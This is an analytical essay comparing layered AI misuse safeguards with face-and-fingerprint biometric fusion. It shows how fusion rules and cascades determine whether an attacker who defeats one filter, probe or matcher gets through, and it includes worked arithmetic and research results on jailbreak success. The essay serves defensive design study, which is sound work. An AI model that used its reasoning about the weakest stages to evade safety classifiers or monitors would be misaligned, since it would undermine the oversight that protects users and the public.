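# Whether layered AI safeguards fail when an attacker defeats only the weakest layer

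## Two systems that combine several checks: AI safeguards and multibiometrics

AI safeguards are the measures companies take to keep people from using an AI model to cause harm. A company that offers a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rarely depends on one safeguard. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes back. Someone who wants help with a weapon might have to defeat every safeguard, or only the weakest. Another branch of security faced the same question earlier.

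Multibiometric systems recognise people by more than one bodily trait, such as face and fingerprint. Many of their designers assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait. Experiments cast doubt on that assumption, beginning in 2009 with those of Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*. Multibiometric systems resemble AI safeguards in structure, because in both, several components each examine some evidence and a rule combines their findings into a single decision. "Layer" and "component" both mean one such safeguard, whether it handles text or fingerprints.

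### One request through an AI pipeline

A nursing student and someone planning a poisoning might use identical words to ask a chatbot how a toxic industrial chemical harms the body.

An input filter examines the request, and sometimes the earlier conversation, before the model answers, so it has to estimate the danger without seeing the answer. Developers build such filters in two main ways, according to a report on members' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. They can instruct an existing language model to label a text as harmful or not, which is quick to set up but uses computing time on every request. Or they can train a dedicated classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, which takes longer to develop but usually needs less computing time to run. Either kind can give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the developer then picks the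 threshold at which the filter blocks. A lower threshold blocks more requests from would-be poisoners, but also more legitimate questions from people such as nursing students.

A request that passes the filter reaches the model, whose training is the next layer. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward the answers preferred by people or by other AI systems working from written principles. The model receives the whole conversation and, unlike a filter, can answer in part, explaining symptoms and treatment while leaving out anything that would help a poisoner. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training of this kind, meant to distinguish news questions, fiction and expressions of anger from conversations that move toward real threats.

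According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods of training a model to refuse requests change its surface behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in place. A user may therefore still get the answer by rewording the request. Security researchers call the reworded request a jailbreak. If developers overcorrect for jailbreaks, the model refuses ordinary medical questions, so they try to reduce both problems at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

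While the model writes its answer, a small classifier called a probe may read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes to produce each word. A probe adds very little delay and can sometimes detect a problem that isn't visible in either the request or the answer, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

An output classifier checks the model's answer, which the input filter could not see. It can score the text as the model produces it and stop the answer partway. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's ShieldGemma models, which have 2 to 27 billion, can both serve as output classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are another example.

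The last layer is a monitor, which reviews traffic, often after the user has read the answer, and can consider many requests together. Twenty related questions about a chemical from the same account may reveal much more than a single question does. A monitor cannot take back an answer, but it can trigger action against the person who asked. In a statement on the misuse of its models for hacking, reported by the security news outlet SC Media, OpenAI said that it might block an output, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, and that enforcement takes repeat behaviour into account. Human reviewers usually come in late. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* lists prompt-level detection, classifiers, abuse monitoring and review by human experts, and notes that the experts look only at what a classifier has flagged. People judge ambiguous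 cases better than programs do, at least for now, but they are slow, and giving them access to private conversations reduces users' privacy.

In the simplest version of this pipeline, the filter, the model and the output classifier can each stop the answer alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more elaborate version, in which software combines the results of several detectors and matches the response to the severity of the case. Responses range from blocking a reply to ending the session or, in extreme cases, contacting the police.

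### One identity claim through a face-and-fingerprint system

A border gate that checks both face and fingerprint is a common example of a multibiometric system. It performs verification, meaning that a traveller claims to be a particular person and the system accepts or rejects the claim. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) sets out the steps of this process.

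Before any of this can work, the traveller has to enrol. The system records her face and fingerprint and stores a template of each under her name. At the gate she states who she is, looks into a camera and puts a finger on a sensor. Two separate programs, called matchers, then go to work. The face matcher compares the new image with the stored face and gives a score *s*₁ for how alike they are; the fingerprint matcher does the same for the finger and gives *s*₂. Neither matcher has access to the other's evidence. A fusion rule *f* combines the two scores into one number, and the system accepts the claim if that number reaches a threshold *t*:

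accept if *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ≥ *t*

For example, a rule might average the scores, which range from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.6. A genuine traveller with dry skin might score 0.9 for her face but only 0.4 for her finger. Her average is 0.65, so the gate opens.

Combining scores in this way is called score-level fusion, and it is the most common form of fusion in the literature. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) gives a practical reason for this, which is that commercial matchers usually provide their scores but seldom their internal data. If a matcher reports only accept or reject, the designer has to combine decisions instead. For example, the system can accept only if both matchers do (an AND rule), accept if either one does (an OR rule), or take a majority vote when there are more than two.

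Much of the early interest in fusion was about helping honest users. Some people, as many as 3 percent according to MIT Technology Review's *Boosting Biometrics*, cannot give a usable fingerprint, and bad lighting or a new hairstyle can cause errors in face matching. A second trait helps the system recognize these users. In *Large Scale Evaluation of Multimodal Biometric Authentication Using State-of-the-Art Systems*, Snelick, Uludag and colleagues examined how commercial face and fingerprint products performed together on nearly 1,000 people. Advocates of fusion also expected the same design to resist fakes.

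### Counting the errors

A biometric system's false rejection rate is the share of genuine users whose combined score falls below the threshold. Its false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get in, measured only on impostors who present their own face and finger. Biometrics researchers call these zero-effort impostors.

An impostor who brings a fake is making a presentation attack, or spoof. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of impostors accepted when at least one trait is fake. (Biggio and colleagues call it the spoof false acceptance rate.) A single system has many such rates, since a photograph and a wearable mask may fool the face matcher to different degrees, and an impostor may fake the face, the finger or both. In symbols, with *P* for probability:

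- false rejection rate = *P*(*f* < *t*, given a genuine user)
- false acceptance rate = *P*(*f* ≥ *t*, given an impostor with no fake trait)
- spoof acceptance rate = *P*(*f* ≥ *t*, given an impostor with a particular fake or set of fakes)

Biggio and colleagues also define a global false acceptance rate for impostors of every kind. It is the average of the false acceptance rate and the spoof acceptance rates, each weighted by how often that kind of impostor appears. Suppose a gate accepts 0.1 percent of zero-effort impostors and 20 percent of those with a fake finger, and that one impostor in a hundred brings a fake finger. The global rate is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3 percent, and fake fingers account for two thirds of it. A laboratory that tested the gate only on zero-effort impostors would report 0.1 percent, about a third of the global rate.

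All these rates depend on the threshold *t*. With a higher *t*, the system rejects more impostors, whether or not they use fakes, but also more genuine users. A system that rejected everyone would have a spoof acceptance rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false rejection rate.

AI safeguards make the same two kinds of error, but the rates have different names. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. Like the spoof acceptance rate, it applies to a particular kind of attack, so a low rate against one jailbreak does not guarantee a low rate against another.

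| Multibiometric system | AI safeguard pipeline |
|---|---|
| Genuine user | Harmless request |
| Impostor | Harmful request |
| Zero-effort impostor | Harmful request in plain words |
| Spoof (presentation attack) | Jailbreak |
| False rejection rate | False refusal rate |
| False acceptance rate | Share of plainly worded harmful requests that get a harmful answer |
| Spoof acceptance rate | Attack success rate |

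The two systems are least alike in the top two rows. A traveller either is or is not who she claims to be, but the same question about the toxic chemical is harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

### Every layer, or only the weakest

Extra components add expense and delay, and people in both fields have justified them by the same belief, that an attacker must defeat all of them. *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, a 2007 conference paper by Ross, puts this strongly for biometrics, saying that it becomes "increasingly difficult (if not impossible)" for an impostor to spoof several traits of an enrolled person. Taken literally, this means that several fakes are harder to make than one, which few would dispute. But the system's security follows from this only if the impostor needs every fake. Ross also mentioned further precautions, such as asking each user for a random selection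 of traits, but a popular account in MIT Technology Review described combined systems as "virtually spoof-proof" without any such conditions.

Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, called this a common claim and gave two reasons to doubt it. A system with more components gives an intruder more points to attack, and the intruder may be able to break the whole system by attacking only some of them. Soon afterwards, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues described a "common belief" that recent results had contradicted.

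In AI, the belief took the name defence in depth, a principle that engineers in many dangerous industries share. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reduces its various definitions to one idea, that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", and finds equivalents in chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. The best-known version is aviation's Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason popularised. Each protection is a slice of cheese, with holes in a different place in each slice. A hazard that gets through one slice runs into the next, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

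Layering safeguards is attractive partly because of the arithmetic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that stacking safety techniques, each meant to be sufficient alone, can dramatically reduce the probability of failure. If two layers each missed one attack in ten, their misses were independent, and an attack had to get past both, only one attack in a hundred would succeed. These three conditions are assumptions about the system, and the Swiss cheese model does not show that they hold.

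*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the model to AI, with slices that included safety culture, information security and transparency. These protect an organisation, and a user's request never passes through most of them. Writers have since applied the model to filters and classifiers that a request does pass through. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails.

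The group's main *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had illustrated the principle with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together cut infections substantially. It also cautioned that such methods focus on preventing accidents and are unlikely to be enough on their own. This matters especially for safeguards against misuse, because the holes line up by bad luck in an accident, while an attacker looks for them and can adjust each attempt based on the last.

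Computer security also has an opposing maxim, that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. Biggio and colleagues cite it to explain why the problem with multibiometrics should not have been surprising. A chain breaks when any one link breaks, so adding a link can never make it stronger and may well make it weaker, whereas adding a slice in the Swiss cheese model either helps or has no effect.

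The two pictures therefore lead to opposite predictions about what happens when an attacker defeats only the weakest layer of a system, whether by fooling one matcher with a fake finger or by getting a harmful request past one filter. On one picture the system has failed, and on the other the attacker has only reached the next layer. Which prediction is right for a given system, and what in its design determines that?

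## How the rule for combining layers decides how many an attacker must defeat

Both pictures are accurate, but they describe different fusion rules. Suppose an attacker has fully defeated one component, so that a face matcher scores his mask as highly as the traveller's real face, or an input filter classifies his request as harmless. How much this helps him depends on how the system combines that component's output with the others.

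Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three kinds of city defence. In the first, the city has a single wall and its safety depends on the builders' total effort, which resembles adding up the components' scores. In the second, the wall is uneven and only its lowest point matters, which resembles letting any component accept. In the third, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, which resembles giving every component a veto.

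### Any, all or most of the components

When components report only a verdict, the usual rules accept an input if at least *k* of the system's *n* components accept it, where *k* depends on the rule. A fully defeated component always accepts, so an attacker who has defeated one needs *k* − 1 more acceptances from the *n* − 1 components that still work.

If any one component can accept on its own, *k* is 1, so an attacker needs to defeat only one component. A border gate that opens for a matching face or a matching finger will open for a fake finger that fools the fingerprint matcher, however good the face matcher is. Adding another matcher makes this gate less secure because it gives an impostor one more trait to choose from. Designers use this rule so that travellers who cannot give a usable fingerprint can still get through. An AI company could end up with the same rule by accident if it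 offered one model through two products with separate filters, because an attacker would use the product with the weaker filter.

Under a veto rule, *k* equals *n*, so an attacker who defeats one component still needs every other component to accept. The system loses only the defeated component's contribution. If three independent filters each miss 1 percent of attacks, together they miss one in a million. Defeating one filter raises the attacker's chances a hundredfold, but only to one in 10,000. Companies have this arrangement in mind when they speak of layers. OpenAI describes the safeguards around its GPT-5.6 models as barriers along a chain of steps, so that an attacker who completes one step still cannot cause severe harm.

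A majority vote falls between the two. With three components, *k* is 2. Once an attacker defeats one, the other two follow an any-may-accept rule, so the attack passes if either accepts it. If each working component accepts 1 percent of attacks, the intact vote accepts about 0.03 percent. With one member defeated, the vote accepts about 2 percent, which is worse than a single working component alone.

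A single layer can also use voting. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a safeguard that makes several slightly scrambled copies of a request, runs the model on each and takes the majority result. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, it lowered the attack success rate only from 74 to 65 percent. All the votes came from the same model, so a request that got past it in one copy probably did so in most of them.

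### Adding up the scores

Counting defeated layers works less well when a system adds their scores, because the attacker only needs a high enough total and can get more of it from one layer than another. For example, a gate that opens when the average of the face and finger scores reaches 0.6 requires a total of 1.2. An impostor whose fake finger scores 0.9 needs only 0.3 from his own face. A face matcher with a veto would reject a score of 0.3 at any sensible threshold, but here the high finger score makes up for it.

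How far one component can make up for another depends on the range and weight of their scores. If scores stop at 1, a perfect fake finger contributes at most 1, and the face must supply the remaining 0.2. If scores have no upper limit, one extreme value can decide the outcome alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that adds a probe's score, weighted 0.55, to a separate classifier's score, weighted 0.45. These scores have no fixed limits, and a high total means that the exchange looks harmful. With these weights, an attacker who lowers the probe's score by one point offsets about 1.2 points of the classifier's score.

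The same compensation also makes the method attractive. It lets the traveller with dry skin through, and it uses information that a bare verdict discards, such as how sure a matcher was. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and a small classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. The two together stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone.

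A fully defeated layer is also the worst case. Biggio and colleagues found that the scores of actual fakes usually fall between those of impostors and genuine users. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, found that the damage depends strongly on the fusion rule, the matcher and the quality of the fake.

### Passing cases from one stage to the next

A cascade may be much easier to beat than a veto system with the same components. Suppose a fast screen catches 95 percent of attacks and sends them to a slower classifier, which catches 99 percent of what it receives, and suppose the two err independently. Of 10,000 attacks, the screen flags 9,500 and lets the other 500 go straight to the model. The classifier catches 9,405 of the 9,500 and clears the remaining 95. In total, 595 attacks succeed, so the cascade stops 94.05 percent.

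Under a veto rule, both components examine all 10,000 attacks. The screen misses 500 and the classifier catches 495 of those, so 5 attacks succeed and the system stops 99.95 percent. The cascade uses the same two components but lets through 119 times as many attacks.

This cascade blocks a request only when both stages flag it, so an attack succeeds if either stage accepts it, which is the any-may-accept rule again. If an attacker fully defeats the screen, the request never reaches the classifier. Fully defeating the classifier is also enough, because the screen cannot block a request on its own.

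Companies accept this weakness because a cascade reduces false alarms as well as detections. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI systems for penetration testing, explains that if the stages err independently, the cascade's detection rate is the product of the two stages' detection rates, and the same holds for false alarms. It adds that the second stage contributes nothing if it repeats the first stage's mistakes. If errors are independent and the screen flags 10 percent of harmless requests and the classifier 1 percent, the cascade refuses 0.1 percent of them, whereas a veto rule would refuse 10.9 percent. The designer can therefore make the screen far more sensitive than would be practical under a veto rule, so that it misses fewer attacks.

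In a mailing-list discussion of biometrics, the security specialist Dan Geer recommended the approach used in medical testing, where doctors screen first with a cheap test that misses few cases and then give a more exact one to the people who test positive (Geer, 2005, *Read two biometrics, get worse results*). Anthropic's system works the same way. Its probe escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic, and the system as a whole refused 0.05 percent. If the probe had refused requests itself at the same setting, it would have turned away at least a hundred times as many.

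A first stage that sends too few requests on for review can make a layered system less accurate than its second stage alone. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 300 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written to look similar. A language model judging every request caught 96.3 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.3 percent of the harmless ones. A cascade that consulted the judge only when a fast classifier was unsure did worse on both counts, catching 93.0 percent and wrongly flagging 15.2 percent, but the judge had to examine only 129 requests.

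The first stage of that cascade could also flag a request without asking the judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a similar rule for Google's models, with two thresholds. A request passes if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold and is flagged as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. Only requests that score in between go to a language model. Under this rule, defeating the language model no longer lets every attack through, because the probe still catches the most blatant ones. An attacker who defeats the probe can still get everything through, because requests with low scores never reach the language model.

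Biometric cascades have the same weak point at the high end of the score scale. *Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems* (Marcialis, Mastinu and Roli, 2024) describes a design in which the first matcher accepts a traveller with a very high score, rejects one with a very low score and requires another trait only for scores in between. The lower threshold is low enough to reject no genuine user, and the upper one is high enough to accept no impostor. If the matchers err independently, the overall false acceptance rate is then the share of impostors that the first matcher passes on, multiplied by the false acceptance rate of the last matcher.

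On scores from 517 people, Marcialis and colleagues found that cascades outperformed the best single matcher, by a wider margin when that matcher came last. But their formula assumes that no impostor clears the upper threshold at the first stage, which holds only for impostors who don't use fakes. The design is meant to let most genuine users in on the first trait alone, so a perfect copy of that trait would usually get an impostor in before the better matcher was used. Roli, Fumera and Marcialis (2012), in *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks*, confirmed with actual fakes that one faked trait can defeat a cascade, but also found that cascades could offer a good compromise between accuracy, speed and resistance to spoofing.

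### Two matchers and a fixed false refusal rate

A fair comparison of the rules uses the same false refusal rate for each, and developers often set that rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set most of the classifiers they compared to refuse 0.1 percent of a set of ordinary conversations. The Gemini researchers instead chose their thresholds using a score that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

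A simple model has two layers, each an independent and equally good matcher, that together may refuse 2 percent of genuine users. On each matcher, impostors' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written Normal(0, 1), and genuine users' scores follow Normal(4, 1). A perfectly faked trait has the same score distribution as a genuine one.

**Summed scores.** When independent scores are added, their means add up, and so do their variances. The sum for genuine users has mean 8 and standard deviation √2, or 1.414. On a bell curve, 2 percent of cases lie more than 2.054 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is

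8 − 2.054 × 1.414 = 5.096

An ordinary impostor's sum has mean 0 and the same spread. To reach 5.096, it must be 3.60 standard deviations above the mean, which happens in 0.016 percent of attempts. If he fakes one trait perfectly, the mean rises to 4. His sum then needs to be only (5.096 − 4) ÷ 1.414 = 0.775 standard deviations above the mean, which happens in 22 percent of attempts.

**Veto rule.** A genuine user now has to pass both matchers, so each must accept √0.98, or 98.995 percent, of genuine users for the pair to accept 98 percent. Each matcher refuses about 1 percent, which puts its threshold 2.324 standard deviations below 4, at 1.676. An impostor reaches that score on one matcher in 4.69 percent of attempts, and on both in

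0.0469 × 0.0469 = 0.22 percent

With one trait faked, he passes the defeated matcher as often as a genuine user would and still has to pass the other by luck:

0.98995 × 0.0469 = 4.6 percent

If the system relies only on the matcher that the attacker has not faked, that matcher can use the full 2 percent. Its threshold is then 4 − 2.054 = 1.946, which an impostor reaches in 2.6 percent of attempts.

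The table also includes the any-may-accept rule. Under this rule, the system refuses a genuine user only if both matchers do, so each matcher can refuse 14 percent of genuine users.

| Rule, with 2 percent of genuine users refused | Ordinary impostors accepted | Impostors accepted with one trait faked |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 0.016% | 22% |
| Veto | 0.22% | 4.6% |
| Either may accept | 0.34% | 86% |
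| The unfaked matcher alone | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Summing is by far the best rule in the first column, so a designer who tested only on ordinary impostors would choose it. But one perfectly faked trait makes its impostor acceptance rate about 1,400 times higher. The veto rule accepts more ordinary impostors, but its rate rises much less when a trait is faked. It still then accepts nearly twice as many impostors as the matcher for the other trait would alone.

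### What a defeated layer still costs

Under a veto, defeating a component removes only that component's contribution, as noted earlier, but the last result also accounts for false refusals. The defeated matcher stops almost no attackers, yet it still refuses 1 percent of genuine users, which uses up part of the allowance. To keep the total at 2 percent, the designer has had to lower the other matcher's threshold from 1.946 to 1.676. In this sense the weakest-link maxim holds even for a veto system, because a useless layer makes the good one more lenient.

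So whether the second layer is worth having depends on how often attackers defeat it. Let *d* be the share of attacks in which they do, and assume for now that they never defeat the first. The veto system then accepts 4.64 percent of attacks in a share *d* of cases and 0.22 percent in the rest. The first matcher alone accepts 2.58 percent either way. The two designs are equally good when

4.64*d* + 0.22(1 − *d*) = 2.58

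*d* = (2.58 − 0.22) ÷ (4.64 − 0.22) ≈ 0.53

When the second layer is used as a veto, it helps only if attackers defeat it in fewer than about 53 percent of attacks. For summed scores, the same calculation gives a limit of (2.58 − 0.016) ÷ (21.9 − 0.016), or about 12 percent. A matcher that one attacker in five can defeat is therefore well worth adding as a veto but harmful if its score is added to the first layer's.

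These figures are specific to this example and would change with the quality of the matchers. The designer can also change them by dividing the allowance for refusing genuine users unequally. Suppose the second matcher, the one suspected of being vulnerable, may refuse only 0.5 percent of genuine users, which leaves about 1.5 percent for the first. The system then accepts slightly more ordinary impostors, 0.26 percent instead of 0.22, but only 3.3 percent of those who fake the second trait. The break-even point rises from 53 to 76 percent. A layer that attackers often defeat may still be worth keeping if it is set to refuse very few genuine users.

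A weak layer can do harm without any attacker. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who developed methods of iris recognition, made this argument in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* with two hypothetical tests. The strong test wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine users, while the weak test makes each error once in 100 attempts. On 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If users must pass both tests, false acceptances fall from 100 to 1, but false rejections rise from 100 to 1,099, for a total of 1,100 errors. If passing either test is enough, the total is the same, but the two error counts are swapped. When both tests are required, the weak test can prevent at most the strong test's 100 false acceptances, so it reduces the total only if it adds fewer than 100 false rejections. Daugman proposed shifting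 the weak test's threshold before combining the two.

Real safeguards can use up even more of the allowance for false refusals than the arithmetic suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven of them around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and gave it 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When each safeguard was used alone, the most restrictive caused 39 refusals, and 60 prompts were refused by at least one of the seven. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the seven change how the model generates its answer, and in combination they produced refusals that neither had produced alone.

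The many refusals did little to stop attackers who knew the defences. The full system let through 2.3 percent of attacks and its best member alone let through 3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed that member, the other six together let through 57 percent, compared with 65 percent for the strongest of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

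### One strong layer or several

Results like these support an old suspicion that designers would do better to focus on one very good safeguard. OscarD (2025) makes this case in the forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, arguing that an intelligent attacker who can overcome defences up to a certain strength may pass any number of weaker ones with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out government hackers who know of an unpatched flaw. One commenter, Chris Leong, compared a stack of weak layers to a row of six children in front of a tank.

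This argument treats a veto system as Varian's city with several walls, where anyone who can climb the highest can climb them all. In Varian's analysis, when only the best effort counts and each builder decides alone how hard to work, one builder does everything and the others rely on him. Teams that each maintain one layer of an AI system could do the same, leaving the company with only one effective safeguard.

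More layers also mean more ways to make a mistake. OscarD points out that components can interfere with one another and that a complicated system is harder to reason about. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports a case of interference from its tests of defences against attackers who plant false information in an AI agent's memory. When the experimenters wrapped four defences around one another, one lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and warned that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

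A second commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers do not see a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. They assume that even an excellent barrier has holes, so they add another, but this does not justify making either one weak. OscarD answered that limited money and staff still force a choice somewhere. The false-refusal allowance is limited too, because enlarging it would annoy honest users whatever the budget.

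The better reply is that a designer can seldom be sure attackers will only ever defeat the second matcher, as the 53 percent in the example assumed. A gate that uses only the first matcher accepts 98 percent of impostors who perfectly fake the trait it checks. If every impostor fakes exactly one of the two traits, the veto system accepts 4.6 percent of them whichever trait they choose. The first matcher alone accepts more than that once about 2 percent of impostors choose the trait it checks.

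The result is much the same when the single layer is stronger. A matcher that separated genuine users from impostors by 5.66 standard deviations instead of 4 would accept only 0.016 percent of ordinary impostors, the same share as the two weaker matchers with summed scores. If attackers always defeat one of the two weaker matchers, the stronger matcher is a better choice than that pair under a veto rule only if attackers defeat the stronger matcher in fewer than about 5 percent of attacks. OscarD concedes the underlying point that even carefully checked software may contain a flaw nobody has found.

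It remains disputed whether attacks differ mainly in strength or in kind. If they differ only in strength, any attack that defeats the strongest layer also defeats the others, so the weaker layers add no protection. If they differ in kind, a weaker layer may stop an attack that gets past a stronger one, and the value of a second layer depends on how often the two miss the same attacks.

Combining different kinds of safeguard has produced clear gains in some experiments. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Adding circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes harmful content, made these models more resistant to attacks that supply examples in the prompt and to attacks on the model's internal activations.

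In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) used a veto rule, despite the paper's title, so any one guard could reject a request or an answer. Across 19 attacks and 15 defences, they found that no single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations made models substantially safer while making their answers to ordinary requests little worse. This test was easier for the defences than Alotaibi and Ahmed's, in which the attacker knew each defence and could search for a way around it. Luo and Han's attackers had to succeed with a single message and could see only the model's replies.

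## What happened when one biometric trait was faked

In the earlier example with two equally good matchers whose scores were summed, perfectly faking one trait raised the acceptance rate from 0.016 percent to 22 percent. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers ran similar tests on scores from real faces and fingerprints, and some of their results were much worse.

### Giving the impostor his victim's face

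Rodrigues and colleagues started the series in 2009 by simulating fakes rather than making them. According to Biggio and colleagues, Rodrigues's team assumed that a successful fake produces the same distribution of match scores as the genuine trait, so they simulated one by drawing scores at random from those of genuine users. They left the impostor's other trait unfaked. Researchers usually call this the worst-case assumption, and it means assuming a perfect fake. It also made the experiments easy to run, because anyone with a collection of match scores could test any fusion rule.

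Two of the three researchers gave detailed figures in a companion paper, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*. In it, Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher from NIST, the US standards agency. They created "virtual" users by randomly pairing faces from one public database with fingerprints from another. In each of ten rounds, they trained the fusion rules on 40 of these users and tested them on the other 60.

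The researchers set each rule's threshold using good-quality samples and ordinary impostors, and did not change it when they introduced the fake. Operators of a working system face the same constraint, because they seldom know that a fake is coming and so cannot raise the threshold in advance.

One of the rules was the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a pair of scores is among genuine users and among impostors. At a threshold meant to accept 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors, it accepted 42.99 percent of impostors who had a perfect fake face and their own finger. A weighted sum of the scores also far exceeded the intended rate, while two rules that Ling and colleagues designed to account for fakes accepted fewer than 5 percent. They found the same pattern in a separate set of NIST scores, first with a fake face and then with a fake finger.

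In a 2010 study of a face-and-fingerprint system, Rodrigues and colleagues found that false acceptances rose dramatically whichever trait the forger faked. Some of their experiments used actual fake fingerprints from a 2009 detection competition. Akhtar notes that the scores of these fakes differed significantly from those of genuine fingers. This was an early sign that fakes could not be assumed to score like the genuine trait in every case, although that assumption seemed reasonable for two-dimensional face recognition.

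Johnson, Tan and Schuckers tested three-trait systems in 2010, using match scores for face, iris and fingerprint and faking some of the traits but not all. Akhtar reports that the acceptance rate again rose substantially and that one faked trait could still be enough, even though a single fake no longer supplied half the evidence, as it does in a two-trait system.

Johnson, Tan and Schuckers also introduced a separate measure, the spoof acceptance rate, and proposed using it to set the threshold. Designers often choose the threshold at which the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. The proposal replaces the false acceptance rate with the spoof acceptance rate, which makes the threshold stricter.

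### Why the likelihood-ratio rule is so exposed

The likelihood-ratio rule had the best results of any rule when Ling and colleagues tested it without fakes, and it suffered most when they added one. Both results follow from how it works. If the two matchers err independently, the rule computes a ratio for each score and multiplies the two:

*f*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = [*p*(*s*₁ | genuine) ÷ *p*(*s*₁ | impostor)] × [*p*(*s*₂ | genuine) ÷ *p*(*s*₂ | impostor)]

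Here *p*(*s*₁ | genuine) is the probability density of *s*₁ among genuine users, or roughly how common that score is among them. The system accepts if the product reaches the threshold. This is the Neyman–Pearson test. If the designer knows the score distributions exactly, no other rule with the same false acceptance rate rejects fewer genuine users.

That guarantee applies only to the two groups in the formula, genuine users and ordinary impostors. Suppose a traveller's finger matches almost perfectly but his face hardly matches at all. He might be a genuine user with a bad photograph, or an ordinary impostor whose finger happens to closely resemble someone else's. The first is far more likely, so the gate opens. He might also be an impostor with a fake finger, but the formula leaves this out because, as Ling and colleagues point out, designers normally estimate the impostor distribution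 only from people who don't use fakes.

How much faking one trait helps an attacker depends on how well each matcher separates genuine users from impostors. Suppose impostors score Normal(0, 1) on both matchers, while genuine users score Normal(5, 1) on the fingerprint matcher and Normal(2, 1) on the much weaker face matcher. A fingerprint score of 5 is about 268,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors. A face score of 0, typical of an impostor, is only about 7 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. Multiplied together, these ratios still favour an attacker with both scores by about 36,000 to 1.

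With the threshold set to accept 1 percent of ordinary impostors, this system would accept 99 percent of impostors with a perfect fake finger but only about 6 percent of those with a perfect fake face. The forger gains most by faking the trait with the better matcher, which also contributes most to the system's accuracy. When the two matchers are equally good, as in the earlier example, the likelihood-ratio rule makes the same decisions as summing the scores.

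### How good does the fake have to be?

Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues simulated fakes of every quality in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (2011), because few forgers can make a perfect copy. They used NIST match scores for 517 people from two face matchers and one fingerprint matcher, which had compared left and right index fingers. They paired each face matcher with each finger to make four systems. For each person, every matcher supplied one genuine score and 516 impostor scores, one for each of the other people.

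They tuned and tested the likelihood-ratio rule on the same scores. This would normally make a system look better than it is, but they did it to give the rule the conditions under which it is optimal. Any rise in false acceptances then had to come from the fakes, not from poor estimates of the distributions.

They described the quality of a fake by a single number between 0 and 1, the fake strength *α*. They modelled each set of scores as a bell curve and placed the fake's curve between the other two:

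mean of fake scores = *α* × genuine mean + (1 − *α*) × impostor mean

The standard deviation followed the same formula. A fake of strength 0 does no better than the impostor's own trait, and a fake of strength 1 is perfect.

When the impostor faked a fingerprint, the acceptance rate rose steeply in all four systems. One system used the right index finger and a threshold meant to accept 1 percent of ordinary impostors, but it accepted more than half of impostors whenever the fake was stronger than 0.15. Fake faces raised the rate more gradually, though it always passed 10 percent once the fake was strong enough. Akhtar and colleagues attributed the difference to the face matchers, whose genuine and impostor scores overlapped more. The fingerprint matcher could therefore catch many impostors with a fake face, more than the face matcher caught with a fake fingerprint.

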